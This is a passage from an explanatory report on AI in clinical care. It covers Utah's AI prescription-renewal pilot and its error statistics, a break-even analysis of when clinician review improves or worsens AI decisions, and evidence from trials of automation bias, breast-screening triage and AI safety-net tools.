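| 1,250 (Phases 1 and 2) | 0.24%, or 1 in 417 | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

A Phase 1 with no serious mistakes would rule out a system that makes one in every 50 renewals. That is a useful test, since a badly designed system might well fail it. But it wouldn't rule out a rate of one in 100, which few people would accept from a pharmacy. Even if both phases were clean, the system could still seriously harm hundreds of people once it handled renewals for a large state. The true rate could also be far lower, but the cases can't show that.

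The bound is also an average over all the drugs. Spread evenly, 1,250 cases come to fewer than seven per drug, and some drugs will be requested less often than others. Hundreds of clean renewals for cholesterol and allergy tablets are little evidence about apixaban, a blood thinner on the list that can cause serious bleeding. If Phase 1 covers 250 patients overall, blood thinners might reach Phase 2 after a handful of reviews, whereas 250 requests in each drug group would give each group its own bound of 1.2%.

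The rule also depends on someone recognising a serious error. Some harm from a wrong renewal, such as slow kidney damage, takes months to appear. A reviewer who sees only the chatbot's notes will also approve a renewal that looks right because a crucial fact is missing, and it will be counted as a renewal without a serious error.

The public figures don't show whether the 13 flagged renewals were serious errors or mild disagreements. If they count as serious errors, the rule of three no longer applies, and the AI's unaided error rate is between about 1% and 4%. If they were mild disagreements, the rule-of-three bound might still hold.

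Phase 3 would make rare errors harder to find. If the system made one serious error per 1,000 renewals and handled 10,000 a year, it would make about ten serious errors in that time. Doctors reading a random 5–10% of renewals would expect to see at most one of them.

### The call to suspend the pilot

The state's medical licensing board, which advises the Department of Commerce, wanted the pilot stopped. The board dated its letter 20 April (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026), but the Associated Press report *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) dates it to March. The board had met the head of the state's AI office in March, which may explain the confusion.

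The board mainly argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. It wrote that patients who renew without this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also objected that it had learned of the pilot only after the launch.

The state refused a day later. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed, and said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot beforehand. It mainly argued that a doctor still reviewed every renewal, so the programme was "already operating safely at the standard of care".

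This is a good defence of Phase 1 but not of the later phases, because the pilot is designed to remove the check that the officials cited to reassure the board.

Others have taken positions in between. In KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, Daniel Aaron, a University of Utah law professor with a medical degree, said the state should suspend and redesign the pilot, partly because he doubted it would produce reliable data. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, asked the board in a June letter to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

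The state did set up a working group with the board, begin the outside review and take one drug off the list. The drug was probably flecainide, which treats heart rhythm problems. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) had proposed removing flecainide, along with terms of service that disclaimed malpractice liability.

### The case for easier renewals

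The best argument for the pilot is that many people have no doctor to ask for a prescription. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and reports that new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. Someone who runs out of blood pressure tablets may stop treatment. The memorandum also cites an estimate linking missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the US.

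Easier renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. Pavelle himself attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting the prescription, including being unable to afford it. There is no good evidence so far that the pilot keeps anyone on their medicine. At three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had only anecdotes about benefits such as round-the-clock service and support for several languages. It had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

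The office also argues that critics compare the AI with an ideal doctor. In ordinary practice, a covering clinician often approves renewals from a queue with little review of each one. Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without reaching the prescriber.

The memorandum plainly states the limits of this comparison. A pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may remember her, and an emergency doctor can examine her. The pilot also covers only long-term illness, where a patient's history matters most.

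### What the system can't see

The Surescripts check gives the system a record of the drugs a patient has collected (a "fill record" in the memorandum's terms), but not her blood tests, blood pressure readings or doctor's notes (a "clinical narrative").

*When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription*, by Jaiswal and colleagues (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, August 2026), centres its critique on what data the system can see. Nonalgorithmic reports that they write that public materials don't show that the system can see laboratory results or physician notes, and that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

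Lisinopril is on Doctronic's list, so the woman in the earlier example could use the service. A rule might require escalation if her potassium is high, but it won't trigger if a hospital measured it last month and nobody told her the result. She answers the chatbot honestly, Surescripts shows that she collects her tablets on time, and the renewal looks routine. More rules about high potassium won't help unless the system has access to the result or escalates when no result is available.

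In a memorandum, the state proposed that patients on certain blood thinners have current lab values on file before a later renewal, and that patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, have a recent blood test. For everyone else, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health record or take a free video visit, but let them decline both. The office reasoned that requiring a record would exclude people without a regular doctor, and that the pilot's drug list already left out the drugs for which a record matters most.

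The second reason is weak. The list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, and the same memorandum names kidney tests as relevant to metformin and some blood pressure drugs. The list also includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug, which both need blood tests for safe use.

The reviewing doctors seem to have noticed the gap. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, when the first reviewer didn't agree to a renewal, it was because they wanted more information, such as laboratory results.

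A renewal can also prompt a visit. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the licensing board, told the Associated Press that when he sees people after six months, he often finds that their history or situation has changed. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, says in Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* that without the visit, patients lose a chance to receive preventive care. How much they lose depends on what the AI replaces, since some clinics already renew prescriptions without a visit. The agreement also limits how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician.

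### Utah's other pilots

Utah has approved more health AI pilots while the first is still under review. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists projects by Legion Health, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic's, and reports that Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on. The state's slides for the licensing board mention about 40 more proposals.

Doctronic's founders hope to add new prescriptions, such as antibiotics, in low-risk cases, and Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports talks between the company and Arizona and Wyoming. Mello considers most drugs on the current list low risk but warns in the same article of "scope creep", in which approval of one narrow use soon leads to a much larger one.

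Legion's pilot covers renewals of some psychiatric drugs. The AI can't change doses or prescribe controlled substances, benzodiazepines (a group of sedatives) or antipsychotics. It must escalate the case if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

Legion's phases resemble Doctronic's, but the state set pass marks for Legion. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 decisions before the next phase, and with more than 99% of the following 1,000 before the pilot moves to random sampling. Doctronic's agreement lists how often doctors agree with its decisions as a benchmark but sets no required score. Doctronic's early results would have missed Legion's first mark whether the state counted one doctor's opinion or the more favorable of two doctors' opinions.

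## Does a clinician's check make AI decisions better?

A clinician's check improves an AI system's decisions only if it removes more errors than it adds. A doctor who reviews prescription renewals in Utah can stop a bad one, but can also delay a good one. In experiments, doctors have missed many of the AI's errors and rejected many of its correct answers, and doctors using an accurate AI often did worse than the AI alone. Most of these experiments used written or simulated cases, though, and the results could be different in clinics.

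### The break-even point

Suppose an AI system makes the wrong decision in a share e of cases. A reviewer corrects a share c of those errors, but also turns a share s of the right decisions into wrong ones. The error rate after review is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

The first part is the errors the reviewer missed, and the second is the errors the reviewer added. Review lowers the error rate only if e·c is greater than (1 − e)·s, so the break-even value of e is s/(c + s). If the AI errs less often than that, review makes its decisions worse.

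A reviewer who catches half of the AI's errors and spoils 2% of its right decisions reduces total errors only if the AI is wrong more than about 3.8% of the time.

| AI's error rate | Errors caught per 1,000 decisions | Errors added per 1,000 decisions | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 18 | 6.8% |
| 5% | 25 | 19 | 4.4% |
| 2% | 10 | 20 | 3.0% |
| 0.5% | 2.5 | 20 | 2.2% |

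The reviewer is equally careful in every row. A check that made sense for one version of a system can therefore become harmful after an upgrade, even if the reviewer hasn't changed.

Agreement rates, like the 97% that Doctronic reports, can't show whether a clinic's doctors make the AI's decisions better or worse overall. A doctor who overrules the AI in 3% of cases might be correcting every error it makes, or the AI might have been right every time and the doctor made 3% of its decisions worse.

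The formula also applies when a doctor uses the AI as an adviser. A case counts towards s if the AI was right and the doctor's final answer is wrong, even if the doctor just stuck with a wrong first opinion.

### When some errors matter more than others

A check can raise the error rate and still protect patients if the errors it catches are worse than the ones it adds. If a caught error would have done k times as much harm, on average, as an added one, review reduces total harm when k·e·c is greater than (1 − e)·s. At a 2% error rate, the reviewer in the table adds about two errors for each one caught, so k must be at least about 2. That seems plausible for lisinopril, because stopping a renewal for a woman who has become pregnant prevents far more harm than two needless one-day delays would cause.

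Review also takes time and money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper about software that reads financial documents, derives a rule that applies equally to prescriptions. Review is worthwhile if the reduction in the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss from an error, exceeds the cost of the review. When review cuts the error rate by 3.2 percentage points, from 10% to 6.8%, and uses $5 of a doctor's time, it is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about $156 on average.

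The rule assigns the same loss to every error, so if review doesn't reduce the error rate, it isn't justified however large that loss is. High stakes alone are therefore not enough to justify a check. There must also be evidence that it reduces errors or that reviewers are especially good at catching the serious ones. The paper notes that its simple version leaves out delays in the queue, which matter to a patient whose tablets run out while she waits for a renewal.

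### Doctors with AI against AI alone

This became a serious question with *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), in which 50 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half of the doctors could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Graders scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group an answer came from. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, while doctors with GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and doctors without it scored 74%. The difference between the two groups of doctors could easily be chance.

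These scores are based on points in a marking scheme, so 92% doesn't mean that GPT-4 was wrong 8% of the time. The AI-alone result also comes from only three attempts at each case, and the estimate of its lead over the unaided doctors ranges from 2 to 30 points. Still, the doctors who had GPT-4 open missed most of the benefit. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may not have known how to prompt it well. In the formula, s rises when a doctor doesn't obtain or use a right answer from the AI.

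Across many fields, people working with AI tend to do better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two does better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that combinations trailed the better of the human and the AI by 0.23 standard deviations. The same team's update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI, with AI agents doing most of the searching and data extraction. Combinations beat humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations but trailed the better of the two by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used for the second comparison, because most experiments never tested the AI alone.

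The better partner is sometimes the human, so a combination that does worse than the better partner may still do better than the AI alone. This result therefore doesn't show that human review usually makes AI worse. The 2024 analysis also found that combining humans and AI improved performance when the humans were better than the AI and worsened it when the AI was better. The break-even formula predicts roughly this pattern, because a reviewer has more errors to catch when the AI is weak and more right answers to wrongly change when it is strong.

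Newer trials show that a better-designed tool can recover much of the lost benefit. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested 70 clinicians using the same kinds of case and scoring scale as Goh and colleagues. Its customised GPT-4 compared its assessment with the clinician's and pointed out where the two disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when it gave its opinion second, and 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section, or 90% according to its abstract. Neither assisted group's score differed significantly from the AI's.

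The pattern also holds for treatment. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about what to do for a patient, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews these trials, reports that the doctors with GPT-4 took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. So there is decent evidence that doctors do better with AI, but much less that adding a doctor improves the results of an AI that already outperforms them on the test.

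### How many errors do reviewers catch?

Few studies report c and s directly, but several give enough detail to estimate them.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, about 80% of ratings were right at every experience level. When it was wrong, the share fell to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and to 46% even among the most experienced.

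The most complete data come from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing an answer and its sources from an AI system called CORA. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that CORA itself was right 87.5% of the time, so the doctors were still less accurate with its advice than CORA was alone.

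The doctors corrected 31 of CORA's 92 wrong answers, so c was about 34%. They finished with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases CORA got right, so s was about 10%. Their break-even point was therefore about 24%, roughly twice CORA's error rate. In 61 of those 67 cases, the doctor had started with a wrong answer and did not adopt CORA's right one.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what happens when an AI system breaks down. Forty-eight participants, over a third of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The AI was right 90% of the time in the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and then 0%. In the first ten, participants scored 81%, below the AI's 90%. They must have wrongly classified between about 10% and 21%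 of the recordings the AI got right, depending on how many of its errors they caught.

When the AI was always wrong, participants were right 58% of the time. They were more accurate than the AI in all three later blocks, but less accurate than participants had been unaided. Only one in eight mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. A human in the loop may therefore catch individual errors without realising that the whole system has failed.

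A clinician's check is clearly useful when the AI is bad enough. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 US critical care doctors chose fluids and drugs to support blood pressure in complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Five experts had rated the options beforehand. Doctors who saw a single AI recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56% of the time, compared with 32% if they had always followed the AI. They must have corrected at least 36% of its poor recommendations, often by choosing a better treatment one step away from the suggested one. Unaided doctors chose an optimal treatment 47% of the time, but the difference between them and the doctors with AI could be due to chance.

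Applying the formula to these results gives rough values for each task:

| Task | AI's error rate (e) | Errors corrected (c) | Right answers spoiled (s) | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, least experienced readers | 30% | 20% | 20% | 38% |
| Mammograms, most experienced readers | 30% | 46% | 18% | 29% |
| Skin questions (Chanda and colleagues) | 12.5% | 34% | 10% | 17% |
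| Heart sounds, first block (Schlicker and colleagues) | 10% | Unknown | 10–21% | 19% |
| Complex sepsis (Sivaraman and colleagues) | 68% | At least 36% | Unknown | 44% |

The worked example used an s of 2%, but in the three experiments that allow an estimate, s was about 10% or more. If doctors behaved like this in practice, their review of an AI system that was right 95% of the time would add far more errors than it removed.

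### Why reviewers miss errors and reject right answers

Automation bias is part of the reason c is low. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues randomised 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they chose. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

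The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and their leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time. Those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, and their leading diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time. If the flawed-advice group did as well as the others on its three clean cases, it reached the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. That is a much higher c than in the dermatology study, perhaps because these doctors could look things up and ignore the AI altogether. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

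*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level.

Supporting evidence can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In the dermatology study, 48 decisions began with the doctor right and CORA wrong. Doctors abandoned the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a cited source supported CORA's answer, and in 2 of the 25 where no source seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and doctors rated the sources after seeing the answer. Still, citations that were supposed to help doctors catch errors may have made them less likely to do so.

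Automation bias can't explain every missed error, because some cases are hard for both doctors and AI systems. For 44 of CORA's 92 wrong answers, the doctor's first answer was wrong too. Even if CORA had not influenced the doctors at all, c, the share of its errors they caught, would have been only about 52%, well below their overall accuracy of 71%.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found something similar. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant that suggested diagnoses as they talked. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the right one 75% of the time with the assistant and 62% without it. When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time if they could see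 the suggestion and 39% if they couldn't. That last difference might be chance, and the research team included the assistant's manufacturer. But if the figures are right, the doctors would have made most of these shared errors without seeing the suggestion.

Automation bias lowers c. Its opposite, automation neglect, raises s because clinicians give the AI's output too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a keynote by Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher, about an experiment with 227 radiologists. The AI read chest X-rays more accurately than 78% of them by one measure, but showing the radiologists its results did not improve their performance on average.

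This makes it hard to fix the problem by telling doctors to be more sceptical. A doctor who overrules the AI more often will catch more of its errors but also spoil more of its right answers. If c and s both double, the break-even point stays the same. The reviewer has to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which requires some information about the case.

One trial managed this. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three. Some of them also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgement of three other AI models. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations. The added information probably raised c, although the summary score can't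 separate c from s. The ratings also shift part of the reviewing to other AI models.

### Errors in AI-drafted messages

Many US health systems now use AI to draft replies to the large numbers of written questions that patients send to doctors' offices. A clinician reads, edits and sends each reply, so the process has a human in the loop in the strict sense.

Biro and colleagues tested this check by asking 20 primary care doctors to review 18 drafts, four of which contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, at least 65% of the doctors missed each error, so c was at most 35%. Only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the flawed drafts unedited, so others edited a draft but left the error in. A record of edits is therefore poor evidence that someone checked the content.

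Review probably still helped, because the doctors are unlikely to have added serious errors to many of the 14 good drafts. Even so, about one message in seven would have gone out with a serious error. In the survey afterwards, 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe to use.

The experiment also weakens the argument that reviewers can be relied on to catch the worst errors. One draft reply treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug, and only five of the 20 doctors caught the mistake. The reply may have seemed reasonable because it would have been sensible advice for a stomach bug, which is more common.

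The experiment planted only four errors, so it can't show how often real drafts are dangerous. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 100 invented messages from cancer patients in which about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Danielle Bitterman, a researcher on that study, says in Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* that human review is essential but "isn't a single solution".

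In live use, clinicians have not used most AI-drafted replies to patient messages. In most of the pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, they used between 12% and 20% of drafts, though the figure rose to 36% at one site after more staff joined. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low adoption, and clinicians who did use a draft nearly always had to edit it. One likely reason is that drafts often lacked relevant facts about the patient, according to an analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations reported in Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026).

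A clinician who writes her own reply isn't exposed to the draft's errors in the same way, so c is probably higher in these pilots than in the experiment. But writing her own reply also means the draft saves her little time. In one of the pilots, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading messages and no less time replying. As drafts improve and clinicians send more of them without editing them, e will fall, but c may fall too.

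### From written cases to clinics

All three variables could be different with real patients.

The AI's error rate, e, is probably higher in a clinic than on the same problem written up as a case. Clinicians had already gathered and summarised the facts for the cases Goh and colleagues used, so GPT-4 didn't have to question anyone or notice that a test was missing. An agent that handles lisinopril renewals has to find the facts itself. Goh and colleagues warn that their result doesn't support AI diagnosis without a doctor's oversight.

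The AI's error rate also varies with the cases. The sepsis system's recommendations looked better than the original doctors' decisions across 6,928 past patients, but only a third of its advice was optimal in the complex cases that Sivaraman and colleagues chose for their experiment. So the same doctor checking the same software could easily improve decisions for complex patients and worsen them for routine ones.

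Newer models make fewer errors, which lowers e. Most of these trials used GPT-4, GPT-4o or Llama 4, all since surpassed by newer models. Chanda and colleagues also ran CORA with GPT-5, itself no longer a recent model, and it got 7% of their exam questions wrong. If doctors had treated its answers as they treated the weaker model's, their review would have doubled the error rate to 14%. On open-ended questions drawn from newly published case reports, GPT-5 was wrong 19.5% of the time, and the same doctors' review would have raised that only to about 21%. These calculations assume that c and s stay the same, which they probably wouldn't. Doctors might trust a better model more, which would lower s, and its remaining errors might be harder to spot, which would lower c.

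The best reason to expect a higher c in practice is that clinicians can see and examine the patient. In a written case, the doctor and the AI have the same facts, so the doctor can only catch faulty reasoning. In person, she might notice that the patient is breathless, or learn that he has been skipping his tablets. But this helps only if she sees or talks to the patient as part of the check. The doctors who review renewals in Utah work from the chatbot's notes, so their situation is much closer to reading a written case.

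Other features of clinics probably lower c. In the experiments, 22% to 50% of the AI's suggestions or drafts contained planted errors, and the participants had little else to do. A doctor in a busy clinic may see a serious error once in several hundred approvals, while other patients wait.

The measured values of s are probably too high, because some answers that lose marks are good clinical decisions. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) points out that many marking schemes penalise a missing test more than an unnecessary one. An AI system loses nothing by listing every test and referral in the textbook, but a doctor has to consider cost and waiting times, and may reasonably leave some tests for the next visit. The same paper cites a prospective study in outpatient clinics in which clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective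 than a conversational AI's. A doctor who departs from the AI's plan because the patient would rather avoid another drug may also lose marks.

In the paper's own small study, nine primary care doctors revised their plans after seeing AI recommendations. They adopted the suggestions selectively and made very few harmful changes. This is encouraging, but the finding is only about changes to the doctors' own plans, so it can't show whether the revised plans were better than the AI's plan alone.

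Large datasets from real care have not settled the question either. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* reports that the clinician's diagnosis was on the AI's list in 84% of 102,059 virtual primary care visits. The clinicians could see the list, and nobody independently established the right diagnosis in every case, so the figure measures agreement rather than accuracy. BMJ Digital Health & AI's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) calls for studies in live clinical settings for this reason.

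A clinic could measure how well its own check works by recording the AI's decision before the clinician sees it, recording the final decision, and using independent experts or later follow-up to establish which was right. This is harder with accurate systems because they make few errors. If an AI system errs in 2% of cases, 1,000 decisions contain about 20 errors. If reviewers catch ten of those, the true share they catch (c) could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Planting known errors would give an answer sooner, as long as the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

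## Where in the workflow should the clinician come in?

A clinician can come in after the AI, before it, or mainly for cases the AI can't settle. The strongest evidence supports the last option, but it comes from breast screening, where the AI reads one kind of image and later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers it missed. In general practice, there is less evidence and the AI can go wrong in many more ways.

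For the woman who wants more lisinopril, an agent in an AI-first clinic would gather the facts and draft the renewal for a prescriber to sign, as in the first phase of Utah's pilot. In a clinician-first clinic, the prescriber would decide, and the AI would interrupt only if it detected a problem. A clinic that divides cases might let the agent renew prescriptions for stable patients with recent blood tests and send everyone else to the prescriber.

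| Arrangement | What the clinician sees | When the clinician decides | Errors most likely to get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | The AI's summary and draft decision | After the AI has gathered the facts, before anything takes effect | Facts the AI never collected |
| Clinician first | The patient, then any alert | Before the AI responds | Mistakes that set off no alert, and alerts that the clinician ignores |
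| Divided cases | Mostly the cases the AI hasn't cleared | After the AI has sorted the cases | Cases the AI wrongly marks as safe |

### The case for separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, whose experiment with radiologists appeared in the previous section, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have argued for role separation. They think doctors and AI systems should handle different cases or different parts of the work, instead of both working on the same decision.

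The evidence on human review gives this idea some support. A doctor's check helps only when the AI's error rate is above the break-even point, and that rate varies from case to case. If it is very low where the AI is confident and much higher elsewhere, a clinic can skip review of the confident cases and have its doctors check the others.

The usual way to divide the cases is with a confidence threshold. The software scores each case for suspicion, for example from 0 to 1, and its maker tests it on past cases with known outcomes to choose a cut-off. Cases below the cut-off count as normal. As with the chest X-ray software, a more cautious cut-off saves less work. In principle, the best cut-off is the score at which the AI's error rate reaches the reviewer's break-even point, after allowing for how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless recall.

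A confidence threshold that worked on past patients may not suit a new scanner or a different population. It also sorts cases by how confident the AI is, not by whether it is right, so cases the AI gets confidently wrong are treated as safe.

### Divided cases in breast screening

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish trial MASAI tested whether AI could identify which mammograms needed two readers. The trial randomised 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*). The software scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

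The radiologists could see the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but it hid the marks until the radiologists turned them on, which they were told to do only after reading the images themselves. They were also told to recall women in the top 1% of risk for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

AI-supported reading found 338 cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women), compared with 262 (5.0 per 1,000) under standard reading, and needed 44% fewer readings. The number of women recalled who did not have cancer was nearly the same, at 772 with AI support and 765 without.

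Finding more cancers isn't always good, because some would never have caused harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the comparison group. The counts were 82 and 93, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The difference between the groups could be chance, but the trial achieved its main aim, which was to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher with AI.

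This is unusually good evidence for changing the human's role, since it comes from a large randomised trial that followed patients for two years. But MASAI tested several changes together. The marks, the instruction to recall the riskiest women, or the second reading of high-risk mammograms could have led to the extra cancers being found, and the trial can't separate their effects. At least one radiologist also read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if none did.

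In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The margins of error overlap, so the remaining radiologist may add little to detection.

### What happens to cancers marked normal?

Germany's PRAIM study has the most useful figures on cases wrongly marked safe. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites, where 119 radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI. Two readers still examined every mammogram. The AI tagged more than half of them as normal, and the radiologist could see this tag before opening the images. For the most suspicious 1.5%, a "safety net"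 raised an alert only if the radiologist had read the images and called them clear.

In PRAIM, after adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women. The study wasn't randomised, and some radiologists used the AI viewer for mammograms tagged normal and then switched to their old software for harder ones, so the researchers had to change their analysis to correct for this. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the AI software. MASAI's similar results make the finding easier to believe.

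Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts from the safety net and changed their minds after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all the cancers in the AI group. They rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and it will take years of follow-up to learn how many of those women had cancer.

Radiologists still found 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms in the AI group that the software tagged as normal, or about one in 7,700. They spent an average of 39 seconds on each of these mammograms, so reading them all once would take about 1,700 hours, or 84 hours per cancer found. The other mammograms took 67 seconds on average, but reading them all once would take little more than an hour per cancer found. Radiologists also recalled 1,885 women with normal tags who turned out not to have cancer, or 94 for each one who did.

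Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no human had read the mammograms tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read everything. The recall rate would have been 15% lower than without AI, rather than about the same. Someone has to decide whether finding cancer in those 20 women justifies the extra reading and needless recalls. More accurate software would change the numbers, but screening programmes would still have to make this kind of choice.

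The 20 cancers also include only those that a radiologist noticed. A cancer that the software and both readers missed would not appear in these figures, because the study did not yet have data on interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a retrospective study, examined the software version that MASAI used. The software gave its top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening but only 45% of interval cancers, so more than half of the interval cancers would have had only one reader under MASAI's rules. Some were probably not visible at screening, so a second reader wouldn't have caught them all.

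A tag may also affect how carefully people look. PRAIM's software scored the control group's mammograms too, but radiologists didn't see the results. Among mammograms the software classified as normal, radiologists found cancer in about one in 4,300 in the control group, compared with one in 7,700 where at least one reader used the AI viewer. We would expect this difference if the word "normal" made readers less alert. But the numbers are small (25 cancers and 20), the groups differed in other ways, and radiologists who could see the tags recalled women with these mammograms at least as often. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that tags do harm, but it is a reason to test their effect.

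### Clinician first, with AI as a safety net

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses AI to check its clinicians' work during ordinary visits. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who treat everything from coughs to chronic disease after three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, ran on GPT-4o and read the electronic record as the clinician filled it in. Each time she finished a section, such as the diagnosis or the prescriptions, AI Consult showed a green tick, a yellow bell that she could open or ignore, or a red pop-up that she had to acknowledge. She could then change her decision or leave it as it was.

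*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool, which Penda had randomly assigned to half of the clinicians in each clinic. Independent doctors reviewed the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group (roughly 29% of visits, compared with 35% without AI) and 13% fewer treatment errors (roughly 49%, compared with 57%).

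Those are substantial gains from a check that leaves the clinician in charge, but the reviewers judged only written notes. An alert that prompts a clinician to write down more of the patient's history will improve her score even if she treats the patient the same way. The reviewers also often disagreed about what counted as an error. Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better. That difference could be chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it.

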